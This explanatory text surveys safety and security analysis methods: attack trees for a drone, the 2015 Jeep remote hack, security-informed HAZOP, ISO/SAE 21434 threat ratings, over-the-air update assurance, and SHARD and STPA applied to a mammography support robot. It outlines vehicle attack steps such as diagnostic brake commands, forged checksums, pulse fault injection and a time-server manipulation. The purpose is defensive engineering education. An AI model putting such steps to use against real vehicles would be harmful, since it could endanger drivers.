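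For real vulnerabilities, SAFT-GT uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public estimate of the likelihood that someone will exploit a given flaw. Pekaric and colleagues assume that the chance of exploitation reaches this score after 30 days, and convert it into a constant rate. A score of 0.1 then implies an average wait of about 285 days before exploitation. Elsewhere in the paper they define the score as covering 12 months, which would make the wait about nine and a half years. The score also covers exploitation anywhere in the world, which is quite different from the chance that somebody attacks this particular drone.

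The researchers accept that the absolute figures are unreliable, and advise users to look only at whether the mean time to failure rises or falls. Even this comparison needs care, because the paper at one point calls a falling value safer, although a shorter time to failure is worse. The comparison also assumes that errors in the scores stay roughly the same between configurations, which is plausible when one library changes, but less so when a patch or a newly published exploit alters what attackers do.

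SAFT-GT leaves countermeasures out of its trees, on the assumption that the databases will not list a patched version as vulnerable. This works for patches but not for a firewall or an isolated network, which protect a component without changing its version. Attack-defence trees include such measures, and *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) uses these trees to match countermeasures to individual attack steps against connected vehicles.

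One of the evaluation's two parts was a two-hour workshop in which seven researchers, who knew more about safety than about security, watched presentations of SAFT-GT and answered questions. None of them had used it. Six found the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one said it was applicable, and the other six were neutral. One participant said of relying on the calculated figures, "I would be skeptical at first," and pointed out that many successful attacks go unrecorded.

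Pekaric and colleagues also timed the programs on the drone system in their laboratory, which had 21 software nodes and 265 dependencies. SAFT-GT found 77 relevant vulnerabilities, and its largest combined tree had 1,845 nodes. A complete run took about 15 minutes, nearly all of it spent finding dependencies and searching the vulnerability database. The model checking took less than four seconds per hazard. A complete run is too slow for a drone that has to react in mid-flight, but fast enough for a quarry that checks its carriers after each software update.

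The timing is weak evidence of accuracy. SAFT-GT found 32 of the 77 vulnerabilities by searching the text of database entries, which is more likely to produce false matches, and the researchers left all 32 in to show that the programs could handle large trees. The databases list only publicly known flaws, and an attack on a sensor with light or magnetism may not involve a software flaw. The researchers did not attack the drone during the evaluation to test the trees' predictions.

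## Road vehicles under attack: security guide words and threat analysis

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway from miles away. According to Fortune (2015), a reporter from *Wired* had volunteered to drive it. Researchers had already sent false commands to cars, and manufacturers had mostly replied that such attacks needed physical access. Miller and Valasek did not need physical access to the Jeep, which had no modifications.

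*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes an attack on a car through its radio. The computer behind the dashboard screen had a mobile phone connection, and one of its internal services accepted commands from the phone network. The same computer was connected to both of the car's controller area networks, the type of shared wiring that the quarry carriers used. Its main chip could not send messages on that wiring, so the researchers loaded modified software onto a second chip that could. From there they could reach the brakes, engine and steering.

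The attackers could operate the indicators, door locks and rev counter with ordinary network messages. To stop the engine or disable the brakes, they used diagnostic messages, which are meant for mechanics and ignored by most of the car's computers above 5 to 10 miles per hour. They could also control the steering only at low speed, because they had to silence the parking-assist computer with a diagnostic message before sending steering commands in its place.

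They reported the first flaw to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014, and the company released a patch on 16 July 2015. Eight days later the phone network blocked the route they had used, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles (USENIX's *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* gives 1.5 million).

An analysis of accidental failures would almost certainly have missed this attack. In an FMEA, the radio's failure modes might be silence, a frozen screen or perhaps a burst of meaningless network traffic, and none of these disables the brakes. To disable them, the radio has to open a diagnostic session with the brake controller and then send the command that mechanics use to bleed air from the brake lines. Some of the car's messages also carry a one-byte checksum calculated from the rest of the message. About one randomly corrupted message in 256 would pass this check, but the researchers worked out the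 formula, so all of theirs passed.

No part failed, either. The brake controller did what it should do for a mechanic. A careful safety team could have listed "brakes bled while the car is moving" as a hazard, and the speed limit on diagnostic messages suggests that somebody had considered something similar. But the team would have had little reason to list the radio as a cause.

### Adding attackers to a HAZOP

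Adelard and City, University of London have developed a version of HAZOP that includes attackers among the possible causes of hazards. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) starts from the premise that attackers leave the list of hazards unchanged but alter the judgement of how likely each hazard is to end in an accident. A security-informed HAZOP therefore still applies guide words to each flow of data, but it adds guide words for security and includes security specialists on the team alongside safety engineers. The safety engineers know what a wrong message would do to the vehicle, and the security specialists can judge whether anyone could send it.

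Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tried the technique in TIGARS, a British and Japanese project. They do not list the additional guide words. "Disclosed" would be an obvious candidate. A secretly copied message still arrives on time with the right value, so "late", "no" and "incorrect" would not lead a team to think of eavesdropping. In their trial, the researchers kept the standard guide words and allowed malicious acts as causes.

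The test vehicle was a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a driverless taxi on private land. It used a camera, a lidar and a trained object detector to follow other vehicles and stop for obstacles. The team concentrated on the data flowing into and out of the learned components, and concluded that an attacker who could alter this data was a credible threat. One published row concerns the camera:

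| Guide word | Deviation | Causes | Hazard | Existing measures | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | No image from the camera | Hardware failure; tampering with the lens | The cart makes an unnecessary emergency stop | Cross-check with the lidar; checks before each test | Detect loss of the camera feed; check image quality |

The second cause requires a different remedy. A check that the camera is still sending images would catch a dead camera but not one with paint over its lens, which still sends a regular stream of useless images. The check on image quality would catch both. The row also lists stopping as a hazard, although designers often regard it as the safe response. The researchers point out that an attacker might trigger the brakes in the middle of a junction.

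Laboratory tests of the same cart showed that this hazard can occur without an attack. The cart sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single braking command forced it to stop completely before it could accelerate again. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the cart should react only after several consecutive commands. That would deal with a stray reading, but probably not with an attacker who can forge commands. The change would also delay genuine braking slightly, so the team would need to recalculate the stopping distance.

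The researchers assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the cart, since anyone can buy a production vehicle and practise on it. This cautious assumption avoids having to guess the probability of an attack, but it makes nearly every attack look credible and gives the team little basis for deciding which to address first. The trial covered only the preliminary analysis, the fourth of the process's seven steps, on a research vehicle with little security of its own. In later steps, analysts identify specific attack scenarios and rank them by the capability they require and the damage they would do.

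### From the worksheet to the case

A row like the one about the camera has to appear somewhere in the assurance case. Bloomfield and colleagues (2013) work through an outline safety case in claims-arguments-evidence form for a device such as a medical infusion pump, and mark what changes when they take attackers into account.

| Claim in the safety case | Effect of considering attackers |
|---|---|
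| The device delivers its service safely | State who might attack and with what resources; add claims that secrets stay secret and that the device does not help attacks on itself or others |
| It will remain safe in future | Cover malicious events as well as accidental ones, and protection that weakens as attackers improve |
| The delivered device is equivalent to the one that passed evaluation | Keep the claim, but examine the supply chain more closely |
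| The design addresses hazards and vulnerabilities | Include sabotage of the development tools and of the evidence |

For the golf cart, the camera row would go under the last of these claims. As in the quarry, accidents and attacks need separate claims. A test in which someone unplugs the camera would support the claim about hardware failure, and trials with dirty, covered and scratched lenses would support the claim about tampering.

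The possibility of attack also casts doubt on the evidence, because someone might falsify a test report or leave out a bad result. In *Security Informed Safety*, Bloomfield (2019) proposes an explicit claim that each piece of evidence is trustworthy, but admits that "evidence about evidence could get horribly recursive". The recursion could sensibly stop where falsification requires several independent people to cooperate. Bloomfield also warns that equipment of little importance to safety can matter a great deal to security, and the Jeep's radio is an example.

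### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

Where a HAZOP starts from the design, a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) starts from the things worth protecting. The international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434, sets out the procedure, and UN Regulation No. 155 makes a risk assessment of the whole vehicle a condition of approval for sale. The standard includes an example of a headlamp system that dips its beam for oncoming traffic, which Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, work through using a draft of the standard:

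1. **Assets.** The team lists what an attacker could compromise and which property matters. For the headlamp, one asset is the network that carries the "lamp on" message, which must arrive intact and on time.
2. **Damage scenarios.** The team describes the harm that would follow and rates it as severe, major, moderate or negligible for safety, money, operation and privacy. Losing the headlamp while driving at night rates as major for safety and operation, and negligible for money and privacy.
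3. **Threat scenarios.** The team describes how someone could cause the damage. An attacker might forge the lamp message or flood the network so that the real one arrives late.
4. **Attack paths.** The team traces the steps. One possible path runs from the mobile phone connection to the navigation computer, through a gateway and onto the headlamp's network.
5. **Feasibility.** The team rates how easy each path is, as high, medium, low or very low.
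6. **Risk value.** A table combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
7. **Treatment.** The team decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with someone else or accept it.

According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), a team can carry out the fourth step by working down from a threat or up from a known weakness. Working down is much like drawing an attack tree. Working up would have helped the Jeep's designers, who could easily have found the open service on the radio's phone connection and then asked how far an attacker could get from there.

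The safety ratings in the second step must follow ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions. Safety and security engineers therefore share at least one scale.

### Rating a forged software update

Many cars now receive software over the air, and a forged update would give an attacker lasting control of whatever it replaced. Suppose an attacker wants a brake controller to install software the manufacturer never issued. The asset is the integrity of the controller's software. The damage scenario, which is severe, is that the car's brakes do not respond at speed.

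The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed adds up scores for five factors, and Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce its values:

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
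| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. With a severe impact, these ratings give risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2.

The first two rows below are invented. The other four use Breier and Hou's scores for an attacker who fires an electromagnetic pulse at a chip while it checks an update or its start-up software, so that the chip accepts software it should reject.

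| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a forged update to a car that checks no signature | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | High | 5 |
| Steal the manufacturer's signing key | 17 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 40 | Very low | 2 |
| Pulse: first person to develop the attack, on their own unit | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low | 2 |
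| Pulse: someone repeating it on their own unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Pulse: someone repeating it in a repair workshop | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| Pulse: a stranger repeating it on a victim's car | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low | 3 |

Without a signature check the risk is 5, so the team reduces it by requiring every update to carry the manufacturer's digital signature. A remote attacker then needs the secret signing key, and the risk of that path falls to 2. However, the standard suggests rating a threat by its easiest path, which may now be the pulse. The pulse's rating runs from very low to high across the four rows, although the chip is the same in each. Developing the attack may take months, but once somebody publishes the method, others can repeat it within a week.

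The choice of attacker matters just as much. Few people would sabotage their own brakes, but using only the last row would miss an attacker who buys an identical controller from a scrapyard and works on it for as long as they like. If all cars of that type share a secret, extracting it from the scrapyard unit may help the attacker break into the others. Giving each car its own keys prevents this, so the attacker again needs time alone with the victim's car.

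A simpler method in the standard rates attacks only by the attacker's point of access, with every network attack rated high and every physical attack very low. The forged update therefore rates high both before and after the team adds signatures, so the rating does not reflect any benefit from the countermeasure. All four pulse attacks get the lowest rating, however weak the chip is.

Breier and Hou conclude that a low feasibility rating is itself a claim about how well the hardware resists attack, which matters for assurance cases. They propose giving a design no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it. For an update check that protects against severe harm, the evidence has to be a test on hardware representative of the production model, and a supplier's description of its countermeasures is not enough. Until there is such evidence, the team uses the scores for someone repeating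 a known attack.

Breier and Hou examined ten published hardware attacks on vehicle components, and seven of them used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. Updates therefore deserve attention, but the ten attacks were hand-picked and all succeeded, so they can't show how often such attacks fail. Breier and Hou have not yet tested whether different analysts using their rules would reach the same ratings.

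### A template for over-the-air updates

A TARA produces ratings and decisions, but someone must still show that the finished car matches them. *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach* describes a vehicle cybersecurity case as an argument that the risks are acceptable at launch and that the manufacturer can deal with threats that emerge later. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada and a Toyota research centre drafted such an argument before the product existed and combined it with the safety argument.

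*Safe and Secure Automotive Over-The-Air Updates*, by Chowdhury, Lesiuta and colleagues, presents an assurance case template, which is a complete argument for a family of products with the evidence left blank. Each blank is labelled with the kind of evidence required and the criteria it must meet. Developers therefore know from the start what they will have to prove, and they cannot lower the standard later to match their results. The researchers derived the claims from ISO 26262 and from SAE J3061, an American guidebook on vehicle security that preceded ISO/SAE 21434.

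Six claims support the top-level claim. Four are that the car's requirements are correct, the design meets them, maintenance keeps the car safe, and the car operates within its assumptions. The other two concern how configurations and changes are managed. The template puts over-the-air updates under maintenance, which has separate branches for safety and security.

Both branches matter because an update can do harm without an attacker. Chowdhury and colleagues mention a faulty update that made a car's head-up display restart repeatedly with bright purple flashes. A technician at a dealership might have noticed the fault, but no technician checks a car that updates itself overnight at home.

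For the security branch, the researchers drew a diagram of how data flows between the manufacturer's server and the car's computers. They then ran it through a Microsoft tool that looks for six kinds of threat, known by their initials as STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each threat came with a suggested countermeasure, which became an acceptance criterion in the template. Finally, they compared the criteria with sample code from Uptane, an open-source design for secure vehicle updates.

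One criterion said that messages open to interception must be encrypted or signed, and a message in the sample code was neither. The weakness involves the way the car learns the time:

1. Each small computer in the car generates a random number. A main computer collects the numbers and sends them, unsigned, to a time server, which returns them with the current time. A small computer trusts the reply only if it contains its own number.
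2. An attacker on the connection intercepts the request and removes all the numbers. The main computer ignores the reply and later sends another request, this time with no numbers in it.
3. The attacker puts some of the original numbers into the new request. The main computer accepts the reply and passes it on, but only the small computers whose numbers the attacker chose accept the new time.
4. If the manufacturer has made each computer check for a recent time before it installs anything, some may install the update while others refuse. The car then runs a mixture of old and new software that nobody has tested together.

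Signing the list of random numbers would prevent this. Chowdhury and colleagues identified the attack by reasoning and did not carry it out, and its last step depends on how a manufacturer builds its system. Even so, fixing the flaw in sample code would cost far less than fixing it in a million cars.

It is less clear that the template revealed something a TARA would have missed, and nobody ran the two approaches side by side. The threat of interception came from STRIDE, which many teams use in the third step of a TARA, so a TARA would probably have listed it too. The template added the acceptance criterion, which led somebody to compare the code with the countermeasure, whereas a TARA alone ends with the decision to sign messages. ISO/SAE 21434 does require verification later in development, so a team following the whole standard might also have caught the unsigned message.

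The template's advantage is clearer for hazards that no attacker causes. A TARA would never include the purple flashes, because no one was trying to cause them, but the template's safety branch has a place for them next to the security claims about the same update. A manufacturer who fills in both branches has to consider faulty updates as well as forged ones.

The pace of updates may be a bigger problem for the approach. Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2024), also at McMaster, expect updates to become so frequent that existing assurance methods cannot keep up. Dantas and colleagues propose revising only the parts of the argument that an update affects, using software to trace the connections. That could be hard, judging by the time-server example, in which a small change to one message affected which computers would install an update.

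### FMVEA and SAHARA

Two hybrid techniques extend familiar safety worksheets to cover attacks. Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) adds attacks to FMEA. Alongside the ways a component can fail, the analyst lists the ways somebody could misuse it, with a vulnerability as the cause. The likelihood depends on the attacker's motives and abilities and on how exposed the component is. An invented row for the forged update might read:

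| Component | Threat mode | Vulnerability | Effect | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake controller | Installs software the manufacturer did not issue | Does not check the signature | Brakes do not respond | High | Medium: skilled attacker, but reachable over the phone network |

Security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment (SAHARA) extends HARA instead. The analyst uses the STRIDE categories to find threats, then gives each a security level based on the resources and know-how an attacker would need and on how serious the result would be. As Chowdhury and colleagues explain, the method combines these levels with the safety integrity levels of ISO 26262. The same attack could produce this row, again invented:

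| Function | STRIDE category | Resources | Know-how | Criticality | Hazard passed to HARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-air update | Tampering | Laptop and network access | Specialist | Life-threatening | Loss of braking while driving |

FMVEA suits a team that already has an FMEA, since it can add rows to the existing table. But like FMEA, it handles combinations of weaknesses poorly. The Jeep attack needed an exposed service on one chip, replaceable software on another and a brake controller that acted on the resulting commands. Each of these could look tolerable in its own row.

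SAHARA brings threats to safety engineers' attention while they are still setting the integrity levels. However, HARA rates a hazard partly by how often the relevant driving situation occurs. That works for a random fault, which is unlikely to coincide with a rare situation such as an icy bend at night, but an attacker can wait for such a situation. A team that passes threats into HARA should therefore assume the worst situation the attacker could choose.

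### Merging the analyses or keeping them apart

Researchers disagree on how far to combine the analysis of hazards and threats. Chowdhury and colleagues argue for a single analysis in the long run. If two teams derive their requirements separately, the requirements may conflict and create new hazards or vulnerabilities, and both teams may miss dangers that arise only when hazards and threats combine. There is also a commercial argument. Bloomfield reports from work on nuclear equipment that companies do not want to pay for assurance twice, or to discover late in a project that a conflict requires them to redesign the system.

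The Jeep is an example of such a conflict. When its brake controller received contradictory messages about whether to brake for an obstacle, it switched off collision prevention. This made it hard for Valasek and Miller to slam on the brakes with forged messages, as they had done in a Toyota Prius, whose controller followed whichever message arrived more often. But anyone able to send contradictory messages could deprive the driver of a safety feature, so a safety engineer could reasonably regard the design as a fault.

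Other measures also improve safety but weaken security, or the reverse. A second sensor protects against the failure of the first but gives attackers another way in. Checking a signature on every message makes tampering easier to detect, but the delay may use up the safety margin in the vehicle's stopping distance.

The case for separate analyses is largely practical. Safety and security use different vocabularies and, as Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out in 2013, different models of what causes harm. The car industry's standards also treat them separately. A merged analysis would need updating as threats changed, even if the list of hazards stayed the same for years. Security also covers more than physical harm. The McMaster template leaves out theft of money and personal data because these do not threaten safety. That is reasonable in a safety argument, but it would be a serious omission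 if the template were the manufacturer's only security analysis.

Analyzing safety and security together does not by itself resolve conflicts between them. Chowdhury and colleagues note that STPA-SafeSec, a method that unifies the two analyses, includes no way to resolve such conflicts. Finding the conflicts is also difficult. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, lists identifying interactions between safety and security risks among the problems that existing approaches and standards leave open.

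The seven-step process from TIGARS offers a compromise. Its third step is to analyse how safety requirements and security policies interact. The team must resolve each conflict, show that the trade-off is acceptable and record the decision. Specialists can then keep their own methods, as long as they share a list of hazards and a description of the design, and meet to compare requirements before anyone builds the system. This seems the most workable arrangement for a car maker that already has two departments and must satisfy two standards, though it depends on whether the people at the meeting have the authority to change the design.

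The people at the meeting would have had to decide how the Jeep's brake controller should handle contradictory messages. An attacker could apply the brakes if the controller obeyed the more frequent message, or disable collision prevention if it ignored both. Authenticating the messages would let the controller reject the false one and keep collision prevention working, provided the check is fast enough for emergency braking and the attacker has not taken over the computer that holds the keys.

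## A robot that supports hospital patients: two techniques on one design

A mammogram requires the patient to hold an awkward position during each X-ray. Some people are too weak to do this, including many wheelchair users, and the radiation prevents a radiographer from holding them up. In Britain, tens of thousands of eligible women have trouble getting screened for this reason, according to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at the University of York, are developing a robot called MammoBot to help these patients.

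MammoBot supports the patient under her arms with two robotic arms. Force sensors at the robot's wrists let it yield to small movements, and thermal cameras track her posture without taking ordinary pictures of her body. The robot is still a prototype, which the team has tried on a weighted mannequin and on one of its own researchers, in front of a mock X-ray machine.

MammoBot has to hold on to a patient who may be frail or anxious and who encounters it only once every three years, whereas a quarry carrier protects people mainly by keeping away from them. Stopping isn't always safe, because it may leave the patient stuck in an uncomfortable position.

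Before looking for hazards, the team agreed on a workflow with radiographers, radiologists and representatives of a spinal injury charity. It has eight steps:

1. Start the robot and run its self-checks.
2. Identify which of the three views comes next (one from above and one at an angle for each side).
3. Detect the patient's posture.
4. Plan a path for the arms, which the radiographer approves.
5. Move the arms.
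6. Make small adjustments.
7. Take the X-ray.
8. Relax the arms and release the patient.

Decision points between the steps, such as "Is the planned path valid?" and "Is the patient OK?", can hold up the process or send it back. The steps and decision points together gave the team 18 places to look for hazards.

### Five guide words for a robot

The team first used Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. The analysts follow information from the sensors through the software to the motors and screens, and apply five guide words along the way. Stefanakos and colleagues redefined these words to suit the services a robot performs. The examples below are from their analysis.

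| Guide word | Meaning | Example | Hazard level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot does not do something when it should | It does not recognise a request to stop | High |
| Commission | It does something without a valid reason | It releases the patient while she still relies on its support | High |
| Early | It acts too soon | The arms move before the patient is ready | High |
| Late | It acts too late | The arms start moving after a delay, and the patient gets more uncomfortable | Annoyance |
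| Value | The data or the movement is wrong | The posture angles are wrong because the calibration has drifted | High |

For each deviation, the team also recorded possible causes, existing protection and a recommendation. The robot may miss a request to stop because the speech recognition fails or the operator's screen does not register an input. The team therefore recommended several separate ways to stop the robot, at least one of them independent of the screen software.

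Applying five guide words at 18 places would give 90 deviations. The team recorded 77, because some of the words add nothing at a decision point. For example, a yes-or-no check made too early amounts to a wrong answer. The team rated 33 of the 77 as high, meaning there was a direct or credible path to harm.

Acting early was much more dangerous than acting late. Seven of the 12 "early" deviations have a high rating, compared with two of the 14 "late" ones, and most of the other late ones are only annoyances. The two exceptions are detecting a fault too late and processing a stop request too slowly. A robot that waited whenever it was unsure would avoid most of these timing hazards, as long as it never delayed stopping.

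### How STPA works

The second technique, STPA, is meant for accidents in which every part works as specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander in *STPA Handbook*. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the descent engines at once. But the sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had made it start early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

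An analyst using FMEA would have looked for a broken part, but no part had broken. Leveson and Thomas treat such accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It uses the feedback to build a process model, a picture of the process's current state, and uses that model to choose its next command. In Thomas's (2024) account of the lander, the leg vibration produced false feedback, the process model wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground, and the computer gave a command that would have been correct after landing.

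STPA has four steps (Thomas, 2025, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*). In the first, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and defines the system boundary. For MammoBot, one loss would be a patient receiving radiation without getting a usable image. A hazard that could lead to this loss is the X-ray beam being on while she is moving.

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback they receive. MammoBot's radiographer commands the robot and the X-ray machine, and the robot's computer commands the arms. Feedback includes the forces on the arms, the thermal images, the status display and anything the patient says. The patient is also a controller, because she can tell the robot to stop.

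The third step is to identify the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. The command to take an X-ray would be unsafe in the following circumstances, all of which appear in some form in the MammoBot study.

| How the command could be unsafe | Result for the X-ray command |
|---|---|
| Missing | There is no image, and the procedure takes longer |
| Wrongly given | An accidental press gives the patient an unnecessary dose |
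| Too early | The patient is not yet still, so the image is poor |
| Too late | The patient has tired and moved |
| Goes on too long | The exposure continues after she reports discomfort |

In the fourth step, the team looks for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. For example, the feedback may be missing, late or misleading, or a radiographer may misread the display or misunderstand how the robot works. The team also considers cases in which the machine does not carry out a correct command. Thomas has proposed a formal structure for these scenarios, partly because newcomers to STPA can get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

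The designers can then turn each unsafe control action into a constraint, such as "nobody can start an X-ray until the patient is still". They can use the loss scenarios to work out how to enforce it. For example, if a misleading display is the likely cause of the unsafe action, a reminder in the manual will not help much.

Stefanakos and colleagues used a narrower version of STPA. They worked from their workflow diagram and considered only unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient, because SHARD had already covered the machine. A full STPA would also have examined the commands the robot's computer sends to the arms.

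### From a premature X-ray to a requirement

In one unsafe control action, UCA28, the radiographer triggers the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture is stable. The team attributed this to a rushed workflow. It leads to unnecessary radiation because a blurred image has to be retaken. The team rated it high and recommended that the machine require a stable posture before exposure.

The same event had appeared in the SHARD analysis under the guide word "early", but with different causes: a failed interlock, a wrong readiness signal, or software that bypasses the check. The two techniques complement each other because someone with only the STPA entry might install a lock to guard against a hurried radiographer without considering what happens if the lock fails.

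The original requirement, R16, was that the robot should maintain the patient's posture during X-rays and notify the radiographer of any deviation. That would not have prevented UCA28, because a hurried radiographer can miss a notification. The revised R16 allows an exposure only when the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready, all at the same time. A new requirement, R24, keeps the X-ray locked until the patient has also agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. (The study labels each requirement with the technique behind it but not with the particular unsafe action, so the link from UCA28 to R16 and R24 is an inference from their content.)

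These requirements still need work before anyone can test them. R21, another new requirement, sets a minimum wait after the patient changes position but doesn't specify its length. A longer wait makes it more likely she has settled, but it also tires her, and the SHARD table lists fatigue and blurring among the effects of a late X-ray. The team will have to find the right length by trying different waits with people who have the relevant disabilities.

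R16 and R24 also concern when an exposure may begin. In UCA31, the patient moves involuntarily during the exposure, and the recommendation is to abort. The 27 requirements do not clearly include stopping the X-ray if she moves.

### What each technique contributed

The STPA identified 35 unsafe control actions, plus seven common errors that could occur at any step, such as trusting the automation too much or misreading a status indicator. These findings and the SHARD results led the team to change all 19 original requirements and add eight.

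| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requirements changed | 10 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The requirements that came only from SHARD mostly concern the machine. For example, no single user action may start a movement or an X-ray, and after a fault the arms must go to a safe posture with low force. Those that came only from STPA concern what people know and feel. The radiographer must check on the patient before each exposure, the display must explain any delay, and the patient must confirm that she has understood critical instructions.

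The two techniques' results overlap more than the table suggests. The study attributes the stricter requirement for stopping the robot to SHARD alone, but three of the STPA entries also recommend giving the patient an easy or always-active way to stop it.

The figures also can't show which technique is better. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that HAZOP, fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions that no longer cover all the causes of accidents. In the MammoBot study, a descendant of HAZOP accounted for more of the changes than STPA did, but the team had restricted STPA to human actions from the start.

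Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards come from bad timing, premature actions and misread system state, not from broken parts. For example, a premature X-ray (UCA28) can happen without any fault. However, the STPA covered only human actions, so it could hardly have produced a list of broken parts. Of the 33 high-rated SHARD deviations, nine are early or late, and another nine are wrong values, with causes such as poor calibration, mixed-up units and corrupt memory. The study therefore supports the claim that many hazards arise without broken parts, but it does not show that technical faults are a minor problem.

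Some of the findings may also conflict. One STPA requirement is that the robot's arms automatically become less rigid when it detects that the patient is in discomfort. But in the SHARD analysis, withdrawing support while the patient still depends on it is a high hazard, and a patient in discomfort may well need that support. Less rigid arms can still provide some support, so the designers need to specify how much.

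The developers carried out the analysis themselves, on a model of a procedure that no patient has yet been through. They know the robot well, but they may share blind spots that an outside team would not. The hazard levels are their own judgements of severity and do not include likelihood. Patient representatives helped design the workflow, but the study does not list them among those who did the SHARD analysis. This is a pity, because someone with a spinal injury may know much better than an engineer how it feels when support suddenly gives way. Stefanakos and colleagues describe their requirements as inputs to later testing, and plan usability studies, simulations and eventually clinical trials.

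### Building the argument from the analysis

The MammoBot study ends with requirements and does not include an assurance case. *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering* (Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak, 2024) presents a pattern that turns STPA results into a GSN argument. The pattern has six levels of goals, each supported by the level below. The right-hand column applies it to MammoBot as an illustration.

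| Level | Goal in the pattern | Possible goal for MammoBot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is free of unacceptable risks of loss | Patients do not suffer injury or needless radiation |
| 2 | The design mitigates the hazards | The beam is not on while the patient is moving |
| 3 | Each control action is safe | The X-ray command is safe |
| 4 | Each unsafe control action is prevented | Nobody can start an X-ray before the patient is still |
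| 5 | Each loss scenario is prevented | A rushed radiographer cannot cause a premature X-ray |
| 6 | Each mitigation is in place and verified | The lock required by R24 exists and works |

The causes identified with SHARD also belong at level 5. "The interlock fails" would be a separate goal beside the one about the rushed radiographer, and it needs different evidence. Ahlbrecht and colleagues suggest using FMEA or a fault tree when a loss scenario involves a component failure.

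Their own example is a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. One unsafe control action is to give no warning when two aircraft are on a collision course. This could happen because the designers assumed pilots react faster than they do, so the warning comes too late. It could also happen because the pilot has selected the wrong mode, in which case one mitigation is clearer feedback about the mode.

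At every level, the pattern also includes the assumptions the step depends on, for example that the team has found all the unsafe control actions for a given command. Standard GSN does not require support for assumptions, but Ahlbrecht and colleagues require a justification for each one, such as a peer review, and record both whether the justification would be adequate and whether anyone has carried it out. In their example, 12 assumptions had an adequate justification on paper, but the team had carried out only eight of those justifications.

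This is an improvement because a reader can see which parts of the completeness claim nobody has checked. But a completed peer review shows only that somebody looked for missing items, and the reviewers may have missed the same things as the analysts.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues link the design, the STPA results and the argument in one computer model, so a program can outline the assurance case and flag gaps. For example, an unsafe control action with no loss scenarios beneath it probably means that the analysis is unfinished. When the design changes, engineers can follow the links to find which claims they need to revisit. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports the same advantage for cases in claims-arguments-evidence form. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that automation can create false confidence, since a neatly generated argument may still be wrong. They demonstrated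 the method on a simplified example and left parts of it incomplete.

For MammoBot, the branch about the X-ray would end at level 6 without evidence. The lock in R24 depends on four true-or-false conditions, so there are 16 combinations, and only one should permit an exposure. A tester could try the other 15 and check that the X-ray stays locked. That would verify the lock's logic, but the lock could still open at the wrong moment if the posture sensor is mistaken. The case therefore also needs evidence that the sensor can tell when a real patient is still.

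### STPA with an attacker

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, adapted STPA to security as STPA-Sec. STPA-Sec starts from losses, rather than from assets as a TARA does. A team of security specialists, operators and experts in the field works from these losses to the vulnerable states that an attacker could exploit. The steps are otherwise the same as in STPA, but for the loss scenarios the team asks how somebody could cause each unsafe control action deliberately, as well as how it could happen by accident.

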